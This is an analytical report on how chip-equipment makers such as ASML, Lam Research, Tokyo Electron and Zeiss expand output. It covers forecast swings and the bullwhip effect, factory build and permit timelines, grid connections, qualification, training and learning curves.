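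ASML issued a cautious forecast in October 2025 and announced 30% growth for 2027 nine months later. If output could grow by 30% a year, starting nine months late would leave it 18% lower at any later date than if growth had started on time. If output could double every year, the same delay would leave it 41% lower.

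## How swings in orders reach parts suppliers

When a toolmaker changes its forecast, it also changes its orders for parts, and its suppliers then change their own orders. The swings tend to grow as they pass up the supply chain, which researchers call the bullwhip effect. For any one company, the usual measure is

bullwhip ratio = variance of the orders it places / variance of the orders it receives

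Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A ratio above 1 means that the company's suppliers see larger swings than it does.

The bullwhip effect comes on top of the accelerator effect, and results from how companies forecast, hold stock and place orders.

### From tool orders to parts orders

Suppose a toolmaker buys one module for each tool from a module supplier, which buys one part for each module from a parts maker. The toolmaker and the module supplier each expect this quarter's orders to continue, and each tries to keep one quarter's supply in stock. Tool orders rise from 100 to 110 for two quarters, then return to 100.

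| Quarter | Orders to the toolmaker | Orders to the module supplier | Orders to the parts maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 120 | 140 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In quarter 2 the toolmaker needs 110 modules for its new orders and another 10 to build up its stock, so it orders 120. The module supplier's orders have risen by 20, so it buys 120 parts for production and 20 for stock. When tool orders fall back, both companies run down their stocks, and orders to the parts maker drop to 70.

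Over the six quarters, the toolmaker's bullwhip ratio is 4 and the module supplier's is 4.75. The parts maker's orders therefore have 19 times the variance of tool orders, which makes the swings about 4.4 times as wide. Yet all three companies receive the same total, 620 orders. A parts maker that hired enough people to fill 140 orders a quarter would need only half of those people two quarters later.

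If tool orders instead start growing by 10% a quarter and keep growing at that rate, orders to the parts maker jump by 40% in the first quarter, rise by only 3% in the second, and then grow by 10% a quarter. In a takeoff, the parts maker would have its hardest quarter at the start, when it has the least reason to believe the growth will last.

### Four causes

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) give the standard explanation in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*. They start with a company that does not use past demand to forecast, can always get supplies after a fixed delay, pays no fixed cost per order and faces stable prices. It does best by reordering exactly what it has just sold, so its bullwhip ratio is 1. If any one of these conditions fails, the ratio can rise above 1.

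When a company uses recent demand to forecast, it treats a rise in orders partly as a sign of more to come, as in the example above. For this case, the result that Lee and colleagues derive can be rearranged as

ratio = 1 + 2ρ(1 − ρ^(L+1))(1 − ρ^(L+2)) / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of any departure from average demand that carries over to the next period, and L is the lead time, the number of periods between order and delivery. If ρ is 0.7 and each period is a quarter, the ratio is 2.6 with a lead time of one quarter and 4.4 with a lead time of four. Longer lead times make the swings worse because the company has to order further ahead. The formula assumes that a company can return surplus stock at no cost, which is unlikely for specialised scanner parts.

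In a shortage, rationing is the most important cause of swings in orders. Suppose a toolmaker can build 80 machines and two chipmakers need 50 each. If the toolmaker divides them in proportion to orders, each chipmaker gets 40. A chipmaker that orders 75 instead gets 48, leaving the other with 32. If both order 75, each gets 40 again, but the toolmaker now has orders for 150 machines when its customers need only 100. The extra orders disappear once the shortage ends.

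The remaining causes are order batching and price changes. A toolmaker that buys parts twice a year gives its supplier two busy months and ten with no orders, even if it uses the parts at a steady rate. Buyers also stock up when prices are low and then stop ordering for a while. Both causes probably matter less for chip tools, where lead times are long and shortages recur.

Lee and colleagues are partly replying to the management scholar John Sterman. In a 1989 experiment, Sterman had people run a simulated supply chain and attributed the swings in orders to their poor judgement, since they tended to forget about goods already on order. Lee and colleagues agree that this happens but show that even perfectly rational companies would produce swings. If they are right, training purchasing managers better would help less than changing contracts and improving information.

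### Evidence from machine tools

Makers of machine tools, which cut and shape metal, have much the same problem as chip toolmakers. Their orders in the United States could change by more than 50% in a year, while the economy's growth rate moved by only two or three percentage points. For *Upstream Volatility in the Supply Chain* (1995), Anderson, Fine and colleagues interviewed companies in the industry and simulated one machine maker and its customer. When they fed in American manufacturing output from 1960 to 1992, the simulated swings in machine orders were about as large as the real ones.

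Skilled labour limits output in the simulation. A recruit is half as productive as a trained worker and takes five years to train, or up to ten if few experienced workers are available to teach. After a lasting 8% rise in demand for the customer's products, the machine maker needs about 20 months to hire enough people to start reducing its backlog. It then hires slightly too many and later cuts some jobs.

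Repeated slumps leave the machine maker with a less experienced workforce. When demand for the customer's products swings by 40% from peak to trough, the machine maker needs 18% more people for the same average capacity, and 47% of its workers are still in training, compared with 33% when demand is steady. If a takeoff began soon after a slump, toolmakers would therefore be short of experienced staff as well as parts.

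Anderson and colleagues also compared the bullwhip effect with the accelerator effect. After the 8% rise, the largest jump in the customer's orders for parts was about a quarter as large as the jump in its orders for machines. The accelerator effect probably causes larger swings than the bullwhip effect for toolmakers too, although their parts suppliers face both. The simulation leaves out cancellations, which would make the swings larger.

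### How chip toolmakers treat forecasts

Chipmakers send toolmakers forecasts, or "soft orders", long before they commit to buying. Cohen, Ho and colleagues (2003), in *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, followed 143 soft orders from a major chipmaker to one of its largest equipment suppliers over 18 months from January 1999. The chipmaker cancelled 43 of them and changed the delivery date of 76 of the other 100. The supplier usually needed three to five months to build a tool, but customers wanted delivery within three, so to deliver on time it had to start work before an order was firm.

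Cohen and colleagues assumed that the supplier chose when to start work on each tool so as to minimise its expected costs, then worked out which costs would best explain when it finished each one. They estimated that the supplier weighed a month of holding a finished tool about three times as heavily as a month's delay, and a month spent on an order that the chipmaker later cancelled about twice as heavily.

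These weights imply a surprising amount of lateness. Even if an order is certain, the supplier's best plan is to balance the risks of finishing early and late:

chance of being late × 1 = chance of being early × 3

In the solution, the tool has a 75% chance of being late, and the possibility of cancellation makes the toolmaker start even later. But a late tool can leave the chipmaker's expensive fab short of output, which costs far more than storing a finished machine.

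The estimates come from one pair of companies, and Cohen and colleagues had no record of when the supplier started work. Their model explains about 40% of the variation in finishing times. If missing parts caused some of the delays, the supplier may have been less cautious than the weights suggest.

A larger study, *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2004), covers one chipmaker and all 78 of its equipment suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53% of the 3,031 soft orders in the study became firm. The researchers modelled how likely the chipmaker was to cancel an order and how long suppliers took to deliver after it became firm, allowing for the tool's price, its technology and the lead time the chipmaker had requested.

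When the chipmaker moved an order's delivery date, earlier or later, the expected delivery time rose by about a week for each month of change. Suppliers that had experienced more cancellations also delivered later, especially when the industry was booming and they had other customers to serve. In turn, the chipmaker cancelled more often with suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues call this pattern tit for tat. Part of it may have a more innocent explanation, since a chipmaker that keeps postponing a tool may not mind if it arrives late.

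In these studies, toolmakers are the suppliers who doubt chipmakers' forecasts. But toolmakers are customers when they buy parts, and a lens or valve maker that has seen a toolmaker's forecasts collapse before has the same reasons to wait.

### The immersion shortfall of 2026

In 2025, ASML cut its forecast for immersion scanners and told its supplier Zeiss to prepare for far fewer than customers turned out to want. Dassen told analysts in July 2026 that this decision was the reason for low immersion output in the first half of the year (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). On its October 2025 results call, ASML had said it expected immersion sales to China to make up a smaller share of its business in 2026 (StatementDog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, 2025).

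Dassen had already mentioned the slow start in an April interview published by ASML. By then, the expected fall in demand had reversed. The company then spent months rebuilding output with its suppliers and planned to make up most of the shortfall in the second half of 2026. Its orders had surged in the last quarter of 2025, so reversing the cut took at least half a year.

If ASML had been able to expand immersion output by 30% in 2026, instead of matching the 2025 level, it would have shipped about 40 more scanners. That is a high estimate of the loss, because customers may not have had fabs ready for all of them.

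ASML has not published the size of the cut or how far Zeiss reduced its own orders, so it is unclear whether the swing grew as it moved up the supply chain. The episode still shows how much harm a wrong forecast can do, even between two companies that work together very closely. Smaller suppliers, which know less about ASML's plans, would probably have taken longer to recover.

EUV scanners had a much better year, largely because suppliers had prepared for growth that came late. Dolphin Research, in notes on ASML's April results call, reports that the supply chain had spent recent years preparing for the output in ASML's 2022 plan. In April ASML expected to ship at least 60 low-NA scanners in 2026, and by July it had raised that to 65. It could hardly have added five scanners within the year if its suppliers had not already prepared. The same preparation probably helped immersion output recover,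 since Zeiss had to restore production rather than build a new plant.

### Why the slowest part sets the pace

A toolmaker cannot ship a scanner without its mirrors, however many lasers it has. If one supplier can grow by only 20% a year and all the others can grow by 50%, the toolmaker will also grow by only 20% a year once its stock of that supplier's part runs out.

A toolmaker with many suppliers will probably have at least one that falls behind. If it depends on 100 suppliers, and each has an independent 99% chance of keeping up with the plan, the chance that all of them keep up is 37%. In practice, the odds depend on how suppliers' problems overlap, since a shortage of a common material could hold up dozens of them at once.

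In 2021 and 2022, Applied Materials and Lam Research could not meet all their orders for chipmaking tools because of parts shortages, including a shortage of chips for the tools' control systems. These parts cost very little compared with a finished tool. Lam shipped some tools incomplete and added the missing parts later, which freed space in its factories but did not give customers a working machine any sooner.

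Parts for different models are often not interchangeable. In the July call, Dassen said that ASML would build almost no more of its older NXE:3600D scanners after 2026, because a particular component they need, apparently an optical unit from Zeiss, will run out. A buyer who wanted more of these scanners in 2027 could not get them by paying more.

Parts also matter more than floor space for now. Fouquet said in the same call that ASML could fit the 30% increases for both 2027 and 2028 into its existing cleanrooms. AlphaSense's *ASML Holding NV Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October call, says ASML hopes to expand further by managing suppliers, shortening cycle times and using space better.

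Small suppliers may have good reasons not to follow a toolmaker's plan. A maker of valves, vacuum pumps or power supplies that sells 5% of its output to toolmakers could easily double that amount, but it may give larger customers priority. A company that makes ceramic parts only for chip tools, however, would have to expand its whole business based on one industry's forecasts, and a bank that looks at its past orders will see swings like those in the table.

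Competing toolmakers can also mislead a supplier they share. If Lam and Tokyo Electron each expect to win 60 of the next 100 etch orders, a valve maker that supplies both receives forecasts for 120 sets of valves. The valve maker would be right to discount those forecasts. But if it did the same in a takeoff, when both toolmakers could sell everything they built, it would have too little capacity.

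Aircraft makers have had this problem too. In 1997, parts shortages kept Boeing from raising 747 production as planned. Cohen and colleagues attribute the shortages to suppliers who did not trust Boeing's forecasts. The Asian financial crisis then reduced demand, and within a year the suppliers' caution seemed justified.

### Possible remedies

Lee and colleagues recommend that companies share information about final demand so that suppliers don't have to guess it from orders. For chip tools, a parts maker would see chipmakers' fab plans as well as the toolmaker's orders. This should help with honest misunderstandings. But the chipmakers in the later studies already shared detailed forecasts, and their suppliers largely ignored the forecasts because a chipmaker could cancel at no cost.

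Contracts can make forecasts more credible by limiting how much buyers can change them. In one type that Lee and colleagues describe, a buyer gives a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer may change it by up to 30% after four weeks and by up to 15% four weeks later, and must then buy that amount. A buyer that first forecasts 100 units could still end up buying between about 60 and 150. The limits would have to start much earlier to protect a supplier that needs a year or more to expand.

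Toolmakers could also discourage inflated orders by sharing out scarce machines according to past purchases, as General Motors has done with cars. But in a takeoff, this rule would favour established chipmakers over newcomers such as Terafab, even if the newcomers had better uses for the machines.

Steadier ordering by customers may be the most effective way to reduce the swings. When Anderson and colleagues changed the customer's forecasts to use 36 months of demand instead of 18, machine orders became much less volatile. Making the same change to the machine maker's forecasts did not affect orders, but it helped the company keep experienced workers. In a takeoff, however, customers who average over three years will be slow to recognise that demand has changed permanently.

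Buffer stocks delay parts shortages. Suppose a toolmaker builds 100 machines a year and wants to grow by 50% annually, but the supply of one part grows by only 20%. If it has 50 spares of that part, it can build 150 machines in the first year, using 30 of them. In the second year it wants to build 225 machines but has parts for only 164. A stock equal to half of the original annual output has therefore delayed the shortage by one year. A change of model could also make any leftover parts useless.

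Dual sourcing, buying the same part from two companies, works best for fairly standard parts such as pumps and power supplies. It helps little with Zeiss's mirrors, since a second supplier would first have to learn to make them. Even for simpler parts, the toolmaker has to qualify the new supplier's version, and splitting the orders leaves each supplier with less revenue to pay for expansion. Both suppliers may also depend on the same sub-tier supplier.

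The remaining option is to buy long-lead parts before customers have ordered the machines. ASML is doing something like this for 2028. Dassen said in July that the company was preparing for 110 low-NA scanners without having orders for all of them. If ASML turns those preparations into firm parts orders, it takes on risk that its suppliers would otherwise bear, and it can better afford the losses.

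Cohen and colleagues simulated the effect of moving risk from supplier to buyer. Halving both the supplier's holding costs and its cancellation costs shortened the average delay by 0.15 months, from a little under 0.4. This was more than the two changes achieved separately, added together. But the simulation covers only how soon a supplier starts work on a tool it already knows how to build. A parts maker deciding whether to pay for a new production line has far more to lose, and would probably need firm orders covering several years.

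## How long a new tool factory takes

A toolmaker or supplier that needs a new factory to expand has to find land, get permits and a power connection, and put up a building with cleanrooms. It also has to train staff and install test equipment and jigs, the frames that hold parts in place during assembly. Then it has to build its first machines and convince customers that they match the ones from the old site. Recent projects took between 15 months and about five years from announcement to opening.

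ASML can fit its planned growth through 2028 into existing cleanrooms, so its new buildings matter mainly for output from 2029 onwards.

### ASML's second Eindhoven campus

In September 2026 ASML broke ground on BIC North, its second large industrial site in the Eindhoven region. ASML (2026) expects to complete the first phase in 2029, with room for at least 3,000 employees. The whole campus could eventually hold 20,000, but later phases depend on demand (Gore-Langton, 2026).

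Preparation for ASML's BIC expansion took 29 months. ASML signed a letter of intent with Eindhoven in April 2024 (Roos, 2026, *ASML's BIC expansion gets the final green light*). The project then needed four formal decisions (Metropoolregio Eindhoven, 2026, *Informatiebrief Besluitvorming ruimtelijke procedures BIC Noord ASML Campus*). Eindhoven had to approve a zoning plan, two neighbouring municipalities had to permit new roads, and the province had to permit nitrogen emissions, which Dutch law restricts near protected nature areas.

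The formal procedure was fairly quick. The province used a special arrangement for the nitrogen permit, citing the global strategic importance of ASML's machines. It received the nitrogen application on 17 October 2025, according to Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Omgevingsvergunning aangevraagd* (2025), and ASML had all four approvals by 11 March 2026, less than five months later. Most of the 29 months therefore went to earlier work, such as design, land purchases and environmental studies. ASML may also not have been in a great hurry, since its orders were modest until late 2025.

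Six of the nine landowners accepted the city's offer, and the council authorised the city to take the other three to court. IO+'s *ASML breaks ground on a 20,000-worker Eindhoven campus* (2026) reports that the city paid €1 million for one house it intends to demolish, and that construction started despite four objections filed with the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

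ASML has moved its target date for the campus both earlier and later. Tom's Hardware reported in *ASML accelerates 50-football-fields-size mega expansion plans in the Netherlands* that the company had brought the date forward from about 2030 to 2028. In March 2026 ASML hoped to have 5,000 employees there by early 2028, but in September it gave 2029 as the date for the first phase. IO+ still expects the first staff in early 2028, which is possible if ASML opens the buildings one at a time. The project's nitrogen study, ASML (2026), uses 2036 as the year of full use.

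Most of the first 3,000 employees at ASML's new factory will move there in teams from existing sites. The factory will therefore have experienced staff from the start, but its first phase will add less capacity than its size suggests. ASML will have to recruit and train other people to use the space the teams leave.

### Lam and the Japanese toolmakers

Lam Research built its largest factory, in Penang, Malaysia, much faster. It announced the project in February 2020 and started construction that May (Ng, *Spotlight on Lam Research expanding global capacity*). The builders finished the roof by March 2021 (MIDA, *Lam Research reaches major construction milestone for Asia manufacturing hub*, 2021), and operations began in May 2021 (Penang Property Talk, *Lam Research opening its largest manufacturing plant at Batu Kawan*). Lam had a plot in an existing industrial park and worked from a temporary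 site nearby during construction. It built the factory during the pandemic and enlarged the building along the way.

Lam Research's Penang factory had already begun shipping its first products, which were modules, by its official opening in August 2021, according to MIDA's *Lam Research strengthens global manufacturing network with largest manufacturing facility in Malaysia* (2021). SemiAnalysis' *Lam Research Is Outsourcing More Than 1/3 Of Their Manufacturing To Malaysia* estimates that the factory increased Lam's manufacturing floor space by nearly 50%. Output grew more slowly. In June 2024, almost three years after the opening, Lam was still aiming to make Penang its highest-volume site, according to Kaur's *For Malaysia's NSS to succeed, parents must encourage kids to study engineering* (2024). Memory makers, which are important customers for Lam, had cut their spending in 2023, so weak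 demand may explain much of the delay.

Tokyo Electron is building a factory in Miyagi, Japan, to make etchers. It announced the project in February 2025, broke ground in June and expects to finish in the summer of 2027. DIGITIMES's *Tokyo Electron to triple output with US$728 million smart fab* reports that the factory should raise capacity to 1.8 times the 2025 level by 2028, and to three times in later years. Capacity would therefore grow by about 22% a year through 2028.

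Tokyo Electron started quickly partly because it was expanding an existing site. It had a similar advantage with its first Miyagi plant, because it had bought the land despite postponing the plant during the financial crisis. When it revived the plan in January 2010, it scheduled construction for June, according to Industrial Info Resources (2010).

Other Japanese projects took one to three years. Hitachi High-Tech's *Completion of New Production Facility for Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment in Kasado Area* (2025) describes an etcher plant that opened 15 months after construction began. Tokyo Electron's production and logistics centre in the Tohoku region took 21 months to build, according to dates from the property-data company estie. Construction began a year after the plan was first reported in SemiMedia's *Tokyo Electronics to build a new semiconductor equipment factory in Japan*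 (2023), so the whole project took almost three years. In October 2022, Canon announced a lithography plant due to open in the first half of 2025 (Canon, 2022). Canon completed it in July 2025, according to Fan's *Canon builds first fab in 20 years to chase back-end boom*.

Schedules can also slip. SemiMedia reported that Tokyo Electron planned to finish a development building in Kyushu in autumn 2024, but the company completed it about a year late, in October 2025 (Evertiq, *Tokyo Electron completes new development facility in Kyushu*, 2025).

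### Why optics plants take longer

Projects at Zeiss, whose optics limit how many scanners ASML can build, are much slower. Zeiss (2022) announced a factory in Wetzlar for the optics of deep-ultraviolet scanners, including immersion scanners. Zeiss (2024) reported that it broke ground in March 2023 and finished the shell 15 months later. But the factory was still under construction in mid-2026, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *ZEISS SMT expands capacity for the future of the semiconductor industry*. It has 12,000 square metres of production space for about 150 employees, while Lam's plant covers about 74,000 square metres. Some of the delay may be deliberate, since ASML told Zeiss in 2025 to prepare for fewer immersion scanners.

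Zeiss broke ground in May 2022 on an expansion of its main site in Oberkochen that will add about 25,000 square metres for production and related work. Staff moved into the new office building in July 2026, and other buildings are to follow in stages.

Zeiss gives several physical reasons for such long schedules. Optics plants need heavy, rigid structures because small vibrations spoil the work. In Jena, builders had to pour each of two floor plates in one piece, which took 14,600 cubic metres of concrete and ten days in all. Cleanrooms need large ventilation and filter systems. Digging and demolition can disturb sensitive measuring machines in neighbouring buildings, and construction must not interfere with production. Running an existing optics plant around the clock would make it harder to expand, because builders would have no hours when the machines are idle. Zeiss already uses prefabricated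 parts to save time, so an urgent project would not save any more time by adopting them.

A tool factory's equipment can cost more than its building. Zeiss spent about €150 million on buildings and infrastructure for an earlier Oberkochen plant and over €300 million on production and measuring equipment, according to Evertiq's *Carl Zeiss SMT opens new facility*. Some of that equipment comes from very small teams. Zeiss gets measuring machines from an Aachen site with about 40 employees, which it took over from Philips in 2024. A new optics hall could easily stand empty while a team of that size builds its equipment.

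Smaller optics suppliers face similar delays. Jenoptik (2025) took about two and a half years to build a micro-optics factory in Dresden.

| Project | Announced | Groundbreaking | Opening | Construction time | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, Eindhoven | April 2024 | September 2026 | 2029 (first phase) | 28–39 months | 2036 (planning assumption) |
| Lam, Penang | February 2020 | May 2020 | May 2021 | 12 months | still expanding in 2024 |
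| Tokyo Electron, Miyagi | February 2025 | June 2025 | summer 2027 (planned) | about 25 months | after 2028 |
| Tokyo Electron, Tohoku | March 2023 | March 2024 | December 2025 | 21 months | – |
| Hitachi High-Tech, Kasado | – | December 2023 | March 2025 | 15 months | – |
| Jenoptik, Dresden | – | about late 2022 | May 2025 | about 30 months | – |
| Zeiss, Wetzlar | October 2022 | March 2023 | unfinished in mid-2026 | over 39 months | – |
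| Zeiss, Oberkochen | – | May 2022 | from July 2026 | 50 months to the first building | – |

Announcement dates are not strictly comparable, because some companies announce a project only after securing the site. ASML's date is when it signed its letter of intent.

### Power connections

Getting a power connection can take longer than constructing the whole building. Some large electricity users in the Netherlands will wait years for capacity from the regional grids. Over 15,000 were waiting at the end of 2025, about 1,000 more than six months earlier, according to Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Voorzienings- en leveringszekerheid energie* (2026), a letter to parliament.

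TenneT, the national grid operator, will extend a high-voltage station near the town of Best to supply ASML's campus. Such work can take years, as another TenneT project in the region shows. TenneT will nearly double the size of the Eindhoven-Oost substation, and *Exclusive look* (Vels, 2026) reports that construction will run from autumn 2026 to mid-2032. It will take that long partly because the station has to keep supplying the region, so workers will install new equipment first and then replace the old equipment step by step.

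A factory could connect to the grid much sooner if it didn't draw power at peak times, such as cold winter evenings. Dutch network users can draw on about 60% of the high-voltage grid's capacity, with the rest in reserve for faults and maintenance. They use about 53% at peak times but only 30% on average at other times. Grid operators now offer contracts for off-peak use only. A cleanroom's ventilation has to run constantly, so the factory would need batteries or a gas generator for the peaks. It would pay more for its electricity, but that would hardly matter under takeoff demand.

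The government could also move toolmakers up the queue. The Dutch regulator already gives priority to projects of great social importance, and a government that considered scanner supply a national emergency could probably add toolmakers to the list.

### Qualifying a new line

A machine from a new production line can work well and still fail qualification because it behaves differently from the machines the customer already has. Fabs tune hundreds of process steps to the exact behaviour of their tools. A new seal or chamber coating may shed a few more particles or slightly change the temperature, and the effect may appear only many steps later. Chipmakers therefore often require toolmakers to get approval before changing a critical part, a supplier or an assembly site. Intel has gone further with a policy it calls Copy Exactly, under which its fabs reproduce each other's equipment and procedures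 in detail.

When a toolmaker moves production, it typically builds a few machines on the new line, compares their measurements with those of machines from the old line, and sends them to customers for trials. Each customer tests the machines on its own processes, running test wafers and then a limited number of product wafers, and compares the yield, the share of chips that work. A supplier that moves production first goes through similar steps with the toolmaker. If the supplier's tests take three months and the toolmaker's take another four, a new parts line adds seven months unless the tests overlap.

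More machines can shorten some of these tests. Suppose a toolmaker has to show that a machine runs for 1,000 hours on average between failures. If failures occur at random, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours of running is

e^(−*T*/1,000)

This falls to 5% after about 3,000 hours, so a failure-free run of that length is reasonable evidence that the machine meets the target. The test takes 125 days on one machine but less than two weeks on ten machines running side by side.

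Testing more units at once can't replace long tests for parts that wear out. Running ten seals for a month each provides little evidence about whether one will last a year. Engineers can sometimes speed up wear with heat or pressure, but only if they understand how the part fails. Some of the wait therefore depends on how long parts take to wear out, and more money can't remove it.

Intel's adoption of High-NA scanners shows how long qualification can take. Intel finished assembling its first High-NA scanner in April 2024. More than two years later, in July 2026, ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) announced that Intel had qualified certain layers of a processor for both High-NA and standard EUV scanners, with matching yields. Much of that time went into developing a process for a new type of machine, so qualifying a familiar scanner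 from a new factory should take far less time, probably a few months.

Under takeoff demand, many chipmakers would accept less testing. If a tool arrives six months early but produces 5% less than a fully tested one, its total output stays ahead until nine and a half years after the tested tool would have arrived. A hidden defect is a greater danger than lower output, because wafers can spend up to six months in a fab and a faulty machine could damage months of production before the final tests reveal it. Fabs inspect wafers along the way, which catches many problems earlier, and a cautious chipmaker could try new machines on its least critical layers first.

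### Training technicians

Toolmakers rarely publish how long a technician takes to learn to work unsupervised. A recruit can probably learn to assemble one type of module within a few months, but learning to align and test a complete scanner may take a year or two. Anderson and colleagues assumed in their model of machine-tool makers that workers take five years to become fully proficient.

Lam found recruits quickly in Penang, which it chose partly because workers there had experience in aerospace and medical manufacturing. It had planned to hire 350 people over three years but expected to have more than 600 by the end of the first year. Makers of etchers and deposition tools can evidently recruit from other industries, at least for module assembly. Recruiting for optics is probably harder. Zeiss's chip-equipment division tripled its workforce in seven years, or about 17% growth a year.

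Training also takes up the time of experienced staff. Suppose a factory has 100 trained technicians and hires 40 recruits. In the first months, each recruit does a fifth of a trained worker's job and takes up half of one trained worker's time:

100 − (40 × 0.5) + (40 × 0.2) = 88

Output falls by 12% before it rises. Once the recruits are fully trained, the factory has the equivalent of 140 technicians. A toolmaker can avoid a dip when the new building opens by hiring a year earlier and training the recruits at the old site, if it has room.

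Housing can limit hiring too. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands to invest €2.5 billion to strengthen business climate* (2024) describes plans for the region that include new homes and express buses to Veldhoven. In an emergency, temporary housing would probably keep a housing shortage from delaying a factory.

### Ordinary and urgent schedules

Many of these steps can overlap. A toolmaker can order test equipment, apply for power and train staff while the builders work. Production can start only when the slowest of these is ready:

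time to first qualified machine = max(building, power, equipment, staff) + first build + qualification

The building time here includes land, permits, the shell and the cleanroom. The durations below are rough estimates for a scanner factory, based on the projects above.

| Step | Ordinary project | Urgent project |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | 12 months | 3 months |
| Building shell | 14 months | 10 months |
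| Cleanroom and installation of equipment | 8 months | 4 months |
| **Building ready** | **34 months** | **17 months** |
| Power connection | 24 months | 12 months |
| Jigs and test equipment | 18 months | 12 months |
| Hiring and training | 18 months | 12 months |
| First machines | 5 months | 4 months |
| Qualification | 4 months | 2 months |
| **First qualified machine** | **43 months** | **23 months** |

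In both cases, construction of the building determines when the first machine can be finished, so producing the test equipment sooner would not bring that date forward.

The urgent schedule is demanding but realistic for a fairly simple building. Lam broke ground three months after announcing its factory, finished the roof ten months later and began operations two months after that. An optics plant would probably take longer.

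Most of the time saved on permits comes from decisions that a government can change. The government can also buy land quickly or offer sites that already have permits. Construction speeds up mainly through longer working hours. Two eight-hour shifts a day, seven days a week, give 112 working hours a week instead of the usual 40. If half of the 14 months for the shell depends on working hours, and the other half is spent waiting for things like concrete to harden and deliveries to arrive, the longer hours shorten the total to about nine and a half months.

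A slow power connection could erase nearly all of the time saved. If the urgent project has to wait 36 months for power, its first qualified machine arrives after 42 months, only one month sooner than in the ordinary project.

A toolmaker has to build for the output it will need when a new factory opens, so a long schedule is a bigger problem the faster the toolmaker grows. If output is to double every year, a toolmaker has to build for 12 times its current output on a 43-month schedule, and 3.8 times on a 23-month schedule. At 30% annual growth, the figures are 2.6 and 1.7 times.

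Preparing sites in advance would be a cheap way to shorten the wait. A toolmaker that already had land, permits and a power connection could finish a factory in 31 months on the ordinary schedule. To double its output every year, it would then have to build for six times its current output instead of 12 times. It could prepare a site without committing to build a factory, much as Tokyo Electron did when it bought land during a slump.

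## How build times fall with experience and redesign

Until a new factory opens, a toolmaker can raise output only by getting more machines out of the space it already has. If all its assembly slots are busy all year, its output is

output = slots × 52 / cycle time in weeks

Halving the cycle time doubles output without any new floor space, if the supply of parts and technicians keeps up. Cycle times fall because workers get faster with practice and engineers change how the work is done. Practice brings slow gains for as long as a company keeps expanding, while a redesign can bring a large one-time gain within months.

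### Learning curves

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described how the cost of an aircraft falls as a factory builds more of them. Wright's learning curve is now usually written for the time that the *n*th machine takes:

T(n) = T(1) · n^(−b)

T(1) is the time for the first machine, and b determines how steeply the curve falls. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the time by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.32 the learning rate is 20%, a typical figure for aircraft assembly. If the first machine takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the hundredth about 230. Building the next hundred machines cuts the time by only about another 45 hours.

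A learning curve can fit the data well and still exaggerate how much practice reduced build times. The classic example is the Liberty ship, a cargo ship that American yards mass-produced during the Second World War. Earlier economists had assumed that a yard's equipment hardly changed once it opened. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), Peter Thompson found that the yards had kept investing, and that this extra capital explained a large part of the apparent learning. Cracks in the ships' hulls suggest that the yards also gained some of their speed by letting quality fall.

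Experience can also fade. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) covers Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. The labour needed for each aircraft fell at first, then rose after Lockheed cut production in the mid-1970s. Benkard estimated that the company lost about 4% of its accumulated experience every month, or almost 40% a year. Layoffs and staff turnover are the most likely reasons.

At that rate, a toolmaker that builds five scanners a month can never have more than 125 scanners' worth of experience (5 / 0.04). If it halves output for a year from that level, it loses 19% of its experience. With a 20% learning rate, its build time rises by about 7%, which is a much less serious problem than losing suppliers.

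When output grows at a steady rate, experience eventually grows at the same rate, even if some of it is forgotten. At 30% annual growth and a 20% learning rate, the labour needed per machine falls by about 8% a year, so the workforce still has to grow by about 20%. If output doubles every year, labour per machine falls by 20% a year and the workforce has to grow by 60%. Experience would make it somewhat easier to staff a takeoff, but a toolmaker would still have to hire and train people extremely fast.

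### ASML's planned cut

ASML is trying to cut its cycle time for EUV scanners from about 22 weeks to 15 or 16 by shortening its testing protocol and reserving its cleanroom cabins for production, according to The Next Web. Prototypes and research machines have been taking up some of the cabins, and Dassen said on the July results call, transcribed by StatementDog, that ASML was finding another place for them. Moving those machines out frees cabins for production, and shorter testing reduces the time each scanner spends in one.

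Practice alone would produce a much smaller cut. If ASML had built 340 EUV scanners by the start of 2026, as assumed earlier, shipping 65 more raises its cumulative output by about a fifth. At a 20% learning rate, the time saved is

1 − 1.2^(−0.32) ≈ 6%

ASML aims to cut the time it takes to build a scanner by 27 to 32%. To achieve that through practice, it would need to have built about three times as many scanners as it has so far. Even if it built 110 a year from 2028, it would not reach that total until the early 2030s.

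Learning could be faster than this if little of the experience with older models carries over to the current one. Suppose ASML learned only as much from its first 340 scanners as it would have from 85 of the current model. Building another 65 would then cut the build time by 17%, which is still well short of the target. Learning curves also describe hours of labour, while cycle time is measured in calendar weeks, so adding a night shift can shorten cycle time without saving any labour.

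Most of the planned cut in build time therefore comes from redesigning the work. Experience still helps indirectly, because after building several hundred scanners ASML knows which tests almost never find a fault.

### How many slots ASML needs

At the new cycle time, ASML can build 38 to 47% more scanners in the same slots. The table shows how many slots it would have to keep in use to meet its yearly plans.

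| Low-NA scanners a year | Slots at 22 weeks | Slots at 16 weeks | Slots at 15 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 (2026) | 27.5 | 20.0 | 18.8 |
| 85 (2027) | 36.0 | 26.2 | 24.5 |
| 110 (2028) | 46.5 | 33.8 | 31.7 |

The shorter cycle time is enough for 2027, since ASML could build 85 scanners in the slots that 65 used to need. A second 30% increase in 2028 would bring total growth to 69%, which would require four to six more slots or a cycle time of 13 weeks. Each additional ten percentage points of growth in 2028 would require about two and a half more slots.

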